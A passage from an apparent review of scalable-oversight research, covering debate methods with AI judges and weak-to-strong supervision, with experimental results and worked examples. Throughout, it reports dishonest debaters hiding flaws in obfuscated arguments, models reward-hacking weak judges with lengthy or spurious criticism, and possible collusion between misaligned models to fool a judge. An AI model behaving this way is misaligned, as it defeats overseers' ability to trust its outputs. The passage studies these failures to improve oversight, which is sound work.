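The original proof also holds only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. A dishonest debater can prevent this by breaking an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false, so that nobody can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but have no specific flaw to show the judge. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies proofs by a single model instead of a debate, also lists obfuscation among the known limits of debate.

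Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem but requires a lot of work from the debaters, who must write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For a large code change, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

Prover-estimator debate keeps debates short but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

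Suppose Alice's conclusion needs 100 subclaims to be true, and three of them are false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 97% probability of being true. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 5%, so the argument fails. To defend it, Alice would have to show that one of Bob's figures is badly wrong, which she cannot do without knowing which subclaims are false.

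A true argument can fail in the same way. If all 100 subclaims are true, Bob can still give each one 97%, and Alice gains almost nothing by correcting a figure that was only three points too low. The guarantee that an honest prover wins therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. A case for a piece of code that rests on many overlapping tests is stable, while a chain of 100 indispensable steps is not. An honest estimator can beat a false argument of either kind, on average, with about as much computing power as the prover uses. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem, which came from the way an earlier version defined stability.)

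This turns a possible ceiling on capability into a restriction on what debate can establish. If the only available argument for a true claim is long and fragile, prover-estimator debate rejects the claim, however capable the debaters are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it could still be a problem for a developer who needs to establish that a system is safe and has only a fragile argument for it.

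The guarantee also holds only when both sides have learned to play the game well, and training may not achieve this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

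In experiments with language models before 2025, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. These gains may come from the debaters passing on evidence, so we can infer little from them about whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but is less capable.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested that harder case. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which saw the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. Under consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

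The study scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for how well a judge identifies correct solutions and another for how well it identifies incorrect ones. It used this measure because raw accuracy overrates a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The table gives the gains in points, each worth 0.01 of macro-F1. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself, first under consultancy and then under debate.

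| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

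Debate helped in the top three pairings. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, because consultancy improved. The gains in the bottom two rows were statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed gains of up to three to five points.

Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. The benefit came almost entirely from the critic's opening statement. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the code tests adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the benefit evidently did not come from giving the judge more argument.

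Debate succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at judging solutions, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. The judges in both pairings also did less checking once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed together, the study cannot show which matters more. With only five pairings as evidence, it presents the rule as a hypothesis.

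Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, bringing the total to eight pairings. They found that debate beat consultancy in five. For the gpt-oss pair, debate beat consultancy on mathematics but not on code. But on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the proposed solution and no arguments, scoring 0.750, compared with 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. The critic had only undone the harm of hearing a one-sided defence. Debate beats this solution-only baseline by more than two points in only four of the eight pairings.

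The results also leave some doubt about how carefully the judges checked. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably erred on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often simply accepted the critic's view. That conflicts with the very high rates of checking in the table, although a judge can check superficially and still adopt the critic's view.

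In a comment on the post, another researcher objected that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer and nobody had to defend a false answer. The commenter compared it to a grader with extra scaffolding and suggested that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the debate was not adversarial, but replied that raw accuracy also improved, by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairings on code and logic. Their experiments therefore show when an honest critic helps, but provide much less evidence about a critic that is trying to mislead.

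### Why there is a floor, and why a better judge gains less

Debate relies on the critic for part of the work, so it starts to help only when the critic is better than the judge at spotting mistakes in the task. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proves a similar result for its own model, in which advice is guaranteed to help a judge only if the judge is less capable than at least one adviser.

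The judge also needs some minimum ability, which general problem-solving skill does not seem to measure well. Gemini 3 Flash solved one logic problem in eight by itself and benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its coding problems and did not benefit at all. This comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but the gpt-oss pair's different results on code and mathematics also suggest that the minimum depends on the task. Before relying on debate, a developer could test for both conditions by comparing the critic's verdicts with the judge's on problems with known answers and reading a sample of the judge's reasoning.

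A stronger judge is closer to the critic in capability, so the critic has less to contribute. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, raised the judge's score under consultancy from 0.692 to 0.805, but its score under debate only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

Upgrading the judge did not make oversight worse, but it removed the reason to use a critic. Debate had already brought the weaker judge up to roughly the critic's level, and a better judge could not go much beyond it. The floor for debate to help therefore rises as the judge improves, but the floor for reaching a required reliability does not. In these experiments the second floor seems to depend mainly on the critic, so a developer who wants verdicts better than 0.84 should probably start by improving the critic.

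### Human judges and their biases

People may gain more from debate than AI judges do, because they know less about the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements from five experiments on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement and gave their confidence. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

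Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), which corresponds to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. Guessing would have scored 50%, and with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the final debate score runs from about 47% to 68%. The experiment is good evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs, but weak evidence that it makes untrained people dependable judges.

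Combining several people's verdicts helped more, with weighted voting raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining verdicts significantly improved accuracy for AI judges, even in larger groups. When panels of similar judges discussed the case, a minority with the right answer abandoned its answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.

Single AI judges had mixed results. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models began at about 85%, so they had far less to learn from the debaters than the human participants did. This fits the finding that a critic must know something the judge doesn't. Unlike the judges in the code and logic experiments, the two models also faced a debater instructed to defend the false statement.

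A skilled advocate for the wrong side can also exploit how people misjudge arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to appeal to a known bias, such as a tendency to trust longer arguments or technical language, without changing the evidence in the story. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was right or wrong. None of the four types of rewriting had a statistically significant effect on its own.

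The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect. Only one side had the advantage, whereas in a real debate the honest side could use the same methods and offset some of it. But a model trained to win would probably be more persuasive than these prompted speeches. The 8.6-point shift is larger than the 7.6-point lead over chance that Carro and colleagues' judges reached after debate. The tasks are different, but both effects are large enough that they could determine whether debate meets a modest reliability requirement.

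### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

If debate rewards persuasion, one remedy is to remove that reward. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, meaning the specific premise or step that causes it. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. The judge reads the transcript and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% for standard debate, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

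The method works for weak judges because it relies on them less. If the two models agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer, so the judge's ability matters mainly when they disagree. Suppose the models agree on the right answer half the time, agree on a wrong answer a quarter of the time, and disagree in the remaining quarter. A judge that settles 50% of disputes correctly will be right in 62.5% of all cases, and one that settles 80% correctly will be right in 70%. With standard debate, which always ends in a dispute, the same judges would score 50% and 80%. In this example, collaboration is better than debate only if the judge settles fewer than two-thirds of disputes correctly.

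The method lowers the minimum ability the judge needs by putting more trust in the models it oversees. The paper assumes that these models follow instructions and reason honestly, and accepts that the method is as vulnerable as debate if they do not. When both models agree on a wrong answer, the judge has little chance of noticing. The method is best suited to capable models that make honest mistakes, and would be a poor defence against models that share a reason to mislead.

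### Training against a judge that does not improve

All of these experiments used existing models without further training. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, which demands far more of the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores a model's answers and training reinforces whatever scores well. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

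*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had shown that training debaters could help a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether debate would keep a weaker judge accurate while the model learned to win the judge's approval. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge did not change during training, and the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

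In the baseline, a model playing Alice wrote a solution, and her score was the share of the judge's eight votes in her favour. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge voted and scored the remaining share. The researchers also trained a model directly on the true answers to estimate the best achievable result.

The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, which is the classic pattern of reward hacking. The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

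| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate's peak accuracy was about two points above the baseline's, which closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. Its stability probably matters more, because developers usually use an AI judge when they don't have true answers, and without those they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

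Debate used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of its training examples improved Alice's solutions, so slower learning could account for some of the delay in reward hacking. However, Alice's accuracy stopped rising about 40% of the way through training and then held steady. The capability gap was small, since the judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself, only eight percentage points below the best debate-trained model. The experiment shows that debate can protect a judge from a slightly more capable model, but not whether it would do so if the gap were much larger.

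Kenton and colleagues tested a wider gap by weakening the judge. They turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Reward hacking then began sooner with the baseline. Debate held up better, and debate with an extra round, in which Alice replied to Bob's criticism, held up better still. Training with the weakened judge and the extra round produced a model almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and no extra round. The extra round didn't help the normal judge because its performance was already stable. Additional rounds therefore seem to let debate work across a larger gap, at least over the range tested.

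The earlier experiments found that rebuttals add nothing, but they measured whether rebuttals improved an untrained model's verdict on a fixed solution, whereas here the reply shaped what both players learned. The benefit also appeared only with a judge too weak to do much checking of its own.

Debate gave Bob a reason to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms kept getting longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured lengthy criticism. In a commentary with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict them in some way.

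Even with the limits, Bob often relied on emphatic language and trivial objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not think this rules out debate, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. Bob's honesty therefore matters less than whether he pushes her towards correct solutions. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. The comparison holds only while both sides are trying to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and debate would then offer no protection.

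A further experiment suggests that the judge still limits what debate can achieve. The researchers trained Bob using the true answers. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but made slow progress when rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for Bob to learn from. Either way, what a critic learns helps oversight only if the critic can convey it to the judge.

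### How training pressure changes the ceiling

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but their results were less encouraging. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues, who used more capable models and harder problems, attribute the difference partly to the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their easier problems, and they had to limit its reasoning to leave it room to improve.

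Whether debate passed its ceiling in that experiment depends on its purpose. It was still working as a way to train a model to give better answers, because accuracy rose, but it was failing as a way to get trustworthy verdicts from the judge. A developer that wants to use the same judge to check the model's work after training needs the verdicts to stay accurate as well.

A judge's reliability can change even when the overseen model does not. The research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to the same problem and then selected the ones that a weaker judge liked best. This imitates some of the pressure of training without altering the model. On a set of coding problems, choosing from up to 20 solutions made the selected answers more convincing to the judge but less accurate. Because the model was unchanged, the drop in accuracy came entirely from stronger selection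 for the judge's approval. On visual logic puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Suppose one in 100 of a model's solutions is wrong but so convincing that the judge prefers it to any correct solution. A developer that takes one solution at random will get one of these 1% of the time. If it takes the judge's favourite out of 20 solutions, it will get one 18% of the time, rising to 63% with 100 solutions and over 99% with 500. A judge that seemed reliable when tested on single answers then fails almost every time, even though neither the judge nor the model has changed.

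Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy on the coding problems. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference, so the critic may not need training. Kenton and colleagues found that it did, since in their preliminary runs a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained gave no improvement over the baseline. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among 20 solutions is mild pressure compared with a full training run, and a fixed critic may be enough until the model learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests and could not rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

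The amount of training data also matters. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the baseline's training reward rose faster and its accuracy on new problems suffered. They infer that learning to exploit a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, because the judge may make the same mistakes on every problem while each problem needs different skills. If so, even a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

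A reported ceiling for debate therefore needs to include how hard the debaters were trained against the judge. Testing with untrained debaters may overestimate the ceiling, and two developers with the same starting model and judge could reach it at different times if one trains for longer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a model trained hard enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process counteracts this. If they are right, a better judge only delays reward hacking, and a developer would have to keep testing the judge during training on problems with known answers that resemble the ones the developer cares about.

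## How much a strong model learns from a weak supervisor

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong supervision relies on the stronger model to learn the task despite the weaker overseer's frequent errors. Here the overseer is called the supervisor and the overseen model the student.

### The three-model experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained three models for each task. The supervisor was a small model that learned from true labels and then labelled new examples. The student was a much larger model that learned only from the supervisor's labels. The third was the same large model trained on true labels, to find the best score it could reach.

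The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures where the student lands between the other two:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the wrong labels cost nothing, and a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor. (The 45% that Kenton and colleagues reported for debate training is also a PGR, but it starts from a model trained with an AI judge alone, so it isn't comparable with the figures below.)

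Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets with two possible answers per question, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which ChatGPT reply human raters preferred). Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model roughly as capable as GPT-2.

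The research group EleutherAI found the same effect with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. Most of its attempts to improve on plain training failed.

### Why a student can surpass its teacher

Burns and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the student already knows much of what it needs. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to show it which judgement to report. Some of their results support this. The largest models did nearly as well on many language tasks with five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as they did after full training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise assumes, in a mathematical model of reward modelling, that the strong network already knows from pretraining which features matter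 for the task.

A student can also improve on its teacher by ignoring noise. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of examples at random. The errors have no pattern to learn, so a student that always gives the likeliest label could in principle get everything right. If the supervisor instead mislabels every long answer, and long answers make up 20% of the examples, the student can learn that rule and will then score 80%, the same as the supervisor. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the first case for linear regression, in which a student with spare capacity filters out noise left over from the teacher's training.

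The difference between these explanations matters for oversight because removing noise can correct a supervisor's random errors but not its systematic ones. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence that the method can draw out knowledge the supervisor lacks, unless the supervisor's errors are known to be systematic.

Burns and colleagues found that in many cases students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students copied some errors. When the capability gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels. Larger students, however, copied fewer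 of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

To discourage the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the supervisor's label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When supervisor and student were close in capability, adding the term gave slightly worse results than plain training.

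The confidence term can also reinforce a wrong answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The student scored 65.9% with plain training, a point above its supervisor, but only 62.2% with the confidence term, a PGR of −11%.

A student's most confident judgement may be about the wrong thing. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods that train models without labels or with labels only for easy tasks. The task was to separate true political statements from false ones, but most of the methods separated them by political leaning. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself, but they point out that it uses confidence terms similar to those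 in some of the methods that failed.

### Why more labels can hurt

A student that perfectly fitted unlimited weak labels would become a copy of its supervisor, and its PGR would be zero. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) work out when extra labels start to do harm. In their simplest case, teacher and student are linear regressions of the same kind. The teacher learns from noisy data, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on m new examples.

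When the number of labels, m, is smaller than the number of parameters, the student cannot reproduce the teacher completely, and it may lose more of the teacher's noise than of the useful signal. The student beats the teacher only when m is in an intermediate range, because it learns too little from fewer labels and inherits the noise if there are more. For some kinds of data, this range splits in two, with a gap where the student does worse than the teacher.

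Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the teacher. Now either the number of labels or the student's size can limit how much of the teacher's error passes to the student. Adding labels eventually removes the student's advantage if labels are scarcer, but helps if size is scarcer.

Those thresholds apply to linear models, but the general pattern appears in language models too. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its teacher, even with a large capability gap between them. Anyone reporting a capability range for weak-to-strong supervision should therefore state how many labels the student learned from. If the method fails, a developer could try fewer labels before looking for a better supervisor.

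### How results change with the gap

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the effect of widening the gap depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a wider gap on PGR | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rises with a larger student | Confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; can exceed 40% across small gaps | Falls with a larger student | Intermediate models |
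| Reward modelling | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on unlabelled conversations |

The chess results look most like evidence of a limit on the capability gap between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues got better results on chess by crossing the gap in stages, with each model labelling examples for the next larger one. This is the training counterpart of the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues analysed. Using stages helped only slightly on the language tasks, and it didn't help in reward modelling because small gaps there were no easier than large ones.

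The result for reward modelling is the most worrying because this task is closest to how developers supervise models. Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. Also stopping training at the best point raised PGR to 30–40%, but finding that point again required true labels.

On the language tasks, a larger student with the same supervisor generally scored higher, so a low PGR does not mean that a stronger student did worse. If the task stays the same, weak-to-strong supervision may have a floor, the capability at which the student first reaches the required accuracy, but no ceiling. A ceiling is more likely when the task gets harder as the student improves, for example if the supervisor has to label work that only the student could have produced.

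*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports larger gains when the supervisor and student are close in size. The supervisors wrote whole answers for the student to learn from. To get cleaner examples, the researchers compared the supervisor before and after it had learned human preferences, and favoured words that had become more likely. A student with 7 billion parameters gained much more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion. But the larger supervisor was also more capable, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller gap or the better teaching made the difference. Isolating the effect of the gap would require keeping the same supervisor and changing the student.

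A student can also lose ability, as happened in the same experiments. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.2 on two tests of following instructions. After plain training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model that had not had the extra preference training, it averaged about 23, the same as the smaller model. Llama3-8B fell from 26.5 to 14.1, below its supervisor's score. The contrastive method instead raised the two students to 52.7 and 41.6. Most of Burns and colleagues' students had no earlier instruction training to lose, but a developer using weak supervision late in a model's training would have to watch for this loss.

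### Shared mistakes

The most accurate supervisor available may not be the best teacher. A supervisor that mislabels 20% of examples at random may teach better than one that mislabels 10% by a simple rule.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version for linear students. The student learns only the supervisor errors it can represent, so its own error depends on those. One example compares two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the largest part of the supervisors' error, and 6 when it can.

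Experiments with language models also suggest that the kind of mistake matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the observed figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

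Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak supervision on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The supervisor's labels reinforce mistakes that both models make but can correct some of the student's other mistakes. Goel and colleagues infer that a student could exceed the score it gets from true labels if training made full use of the information that only the supervisor has. That score, the "best score" in the PGR formula, would then not be a true maximum.

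This can be reconciled with the finding that supervisors close in size to the student work better. A larger supervisor usually makes fewer mistakes, and at a given accuracy, a supervisor is more useful if its mistakes differ from the student's. A developer would want both, but that is getting harder because models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, as Goel and colleagues found. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. If a company uses its previous model to supervise its next one, the two are therefore especially likely to share mistakes.

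Shared weaknesses can also make a supervisor too lenient when it grades a student's answers. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges in the study favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

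Using several supervisors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same figure and implies that adding more judges with that correlation would never raise it above about 4.8.

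Comparing supervisors cannot reveal an error that they all make. Li and Cai construct two cases in which everything observable without true labels is the same, including the supervisors' answers and what the student learns from them. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one case and worse in the other. Without true labels, no method can distinguish the cases more reliably than chance, but a modest number of true labels can be enough to do so. The number needed to choose among supervisors depends partly on how many candidates there are, but not on the size of the student.

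### What a constant PGR can hide

PGR is a fraction of a gap, so when the gap widens, PGR can stay the same while the student falls further short of what it could do. Lang and colleagues trained the same Qwen-14B student with two different supervisors. The results below are for plain training on SciQ (science questions) and CosmosQA (reading comprehension).

| Task and supervisor | Supervisor | Student | Trained on true labels | PGR | Shortfall in points |
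|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% | 5.3 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% | 15.5 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% | 8.4 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% | 17.7 |

The method's PGR is the same with either supervisor, but with the weaker one the student falls two to three times as far short of its best score. A developer that plotted PGR against the capability gap would see a flat line and might conclude that no ceiling was nearby.

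To find a ceiling, the developer has to start from the required reliability, r. If the supervisor scores w and the model trained on true labels scores s, the student needs a PGR of at least (r − w)/(s − w). Reaching 90% on SciQ takes a PGR of 65% with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor and 88% with GPT-2. In Lang and colleagues' own method, the student uses its own answers when it probably knows them and the weak labels otherwise. The student reached 90% with Qwen-1.8B (PGR 71%, score 90.6%) but not with GPT-2 (PGR 65%, score 83.3%). No supervisor can get this student to 95% by closing the gap, because it scores only 93.4% when trained on true labels.

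When a task requires high reliability, a student with a good PGR can still make far too many errors. If the supervisor scores 90%, the student 98% and the model trained on true labels 99.9%, the PGR is 0.81, but the student makes 20 times as many errors as the model trained on true labels.

The remaining mistakes may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose a supervisor classifies 1,000 computer commands as safe or dangerous and gets 900 right. The student gets 980 right, and would get all 1,000 right if trained on true labels, so the PGR is 0.8. If the student's 20 mistakes are the only 20 dangerous commands, it misses every dangerous command and is useless as a classifier. A developer should therefore calculate PGR separately for the errors it most needs to avoid, though with only 20 such cases the result would be very imprecise.

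PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with its own earlier performance, so it can be positive even when training made the student worse. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.2 to 23, but its PGR would be slightly above zero because it still scored marginally higher than its 3-billion-parameter supervisor.

Calculating PGR also requires true labels, both to score the models and to train the third one. Developers can therefore measure it only on tasks where they could have trained the student on true labels. On tasks where they need weak supervision, they have to assume that a PGR measured on other tasks applies there too.

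### Replacing the weak model with a person

Burns and colleagues describe two ways their experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be when humans supervise more capable models.

Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, since they learn from human writing. A student model trained on human labels could then learn to predict the human's answers, including the mistakes, rather than the correct answers. The student models that Burns and colleagues tested had no comparable training in imitating small language models, so the finding that larger students copy fewer errors may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues reply that training methods can discourage imitation. In early tests with artificial errors that were easy to copy, the confidence term still sometimes helped.

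The experiments also used tasks that people can already do. The students had probably read similar questions and answers during pretraining, so the knowledge was easy to bring out. Nobody has written down the answers to problems beyond human ability, and if a model learned to solve them in some other way, its knowledge may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues offer one piece of contrary evidence from computer vision. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without any labels, and these students did much better than AlexNet.

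A student that has learned from wrong labels also seems to retain some information about the right answers. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the student's internal activity, using true labels. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the student had not been trained on the task and 78% of the time when the student had first learned from weak labels, compared with 82% for a student trained fully on true labels. So a person who could check even some of the answers might get more correct answers from the student's internal activity than from its replies. The checked answers would still have to cover the right kinds of questions.

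The experiments did not test what happens when developers use the student as a reward model and train another model to score well on it, which Burns and colleagues list as an open question. The debate experiments are a reason for concern, because models trained that way learned to exploit their judges' mistakes. A reward model with a high PGR on ordinary replies could still have errors that a second model would find. The experiments also did not include students that had a reason to hide what they knew.

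The experiments may be too pessimistic in one respect. Their supervisors labelled examples without help, whereas a person could use debate, AI critics or more time to produce better labels. Burns and colleagues see weak-to-strong training as a complement to such methods. Better labels would leave the student a smaller gap to close, but they would still contain mistakes that both the person and the assisting models make.

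### From small models to production

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents research ways to raise PGR for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. Both models had to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

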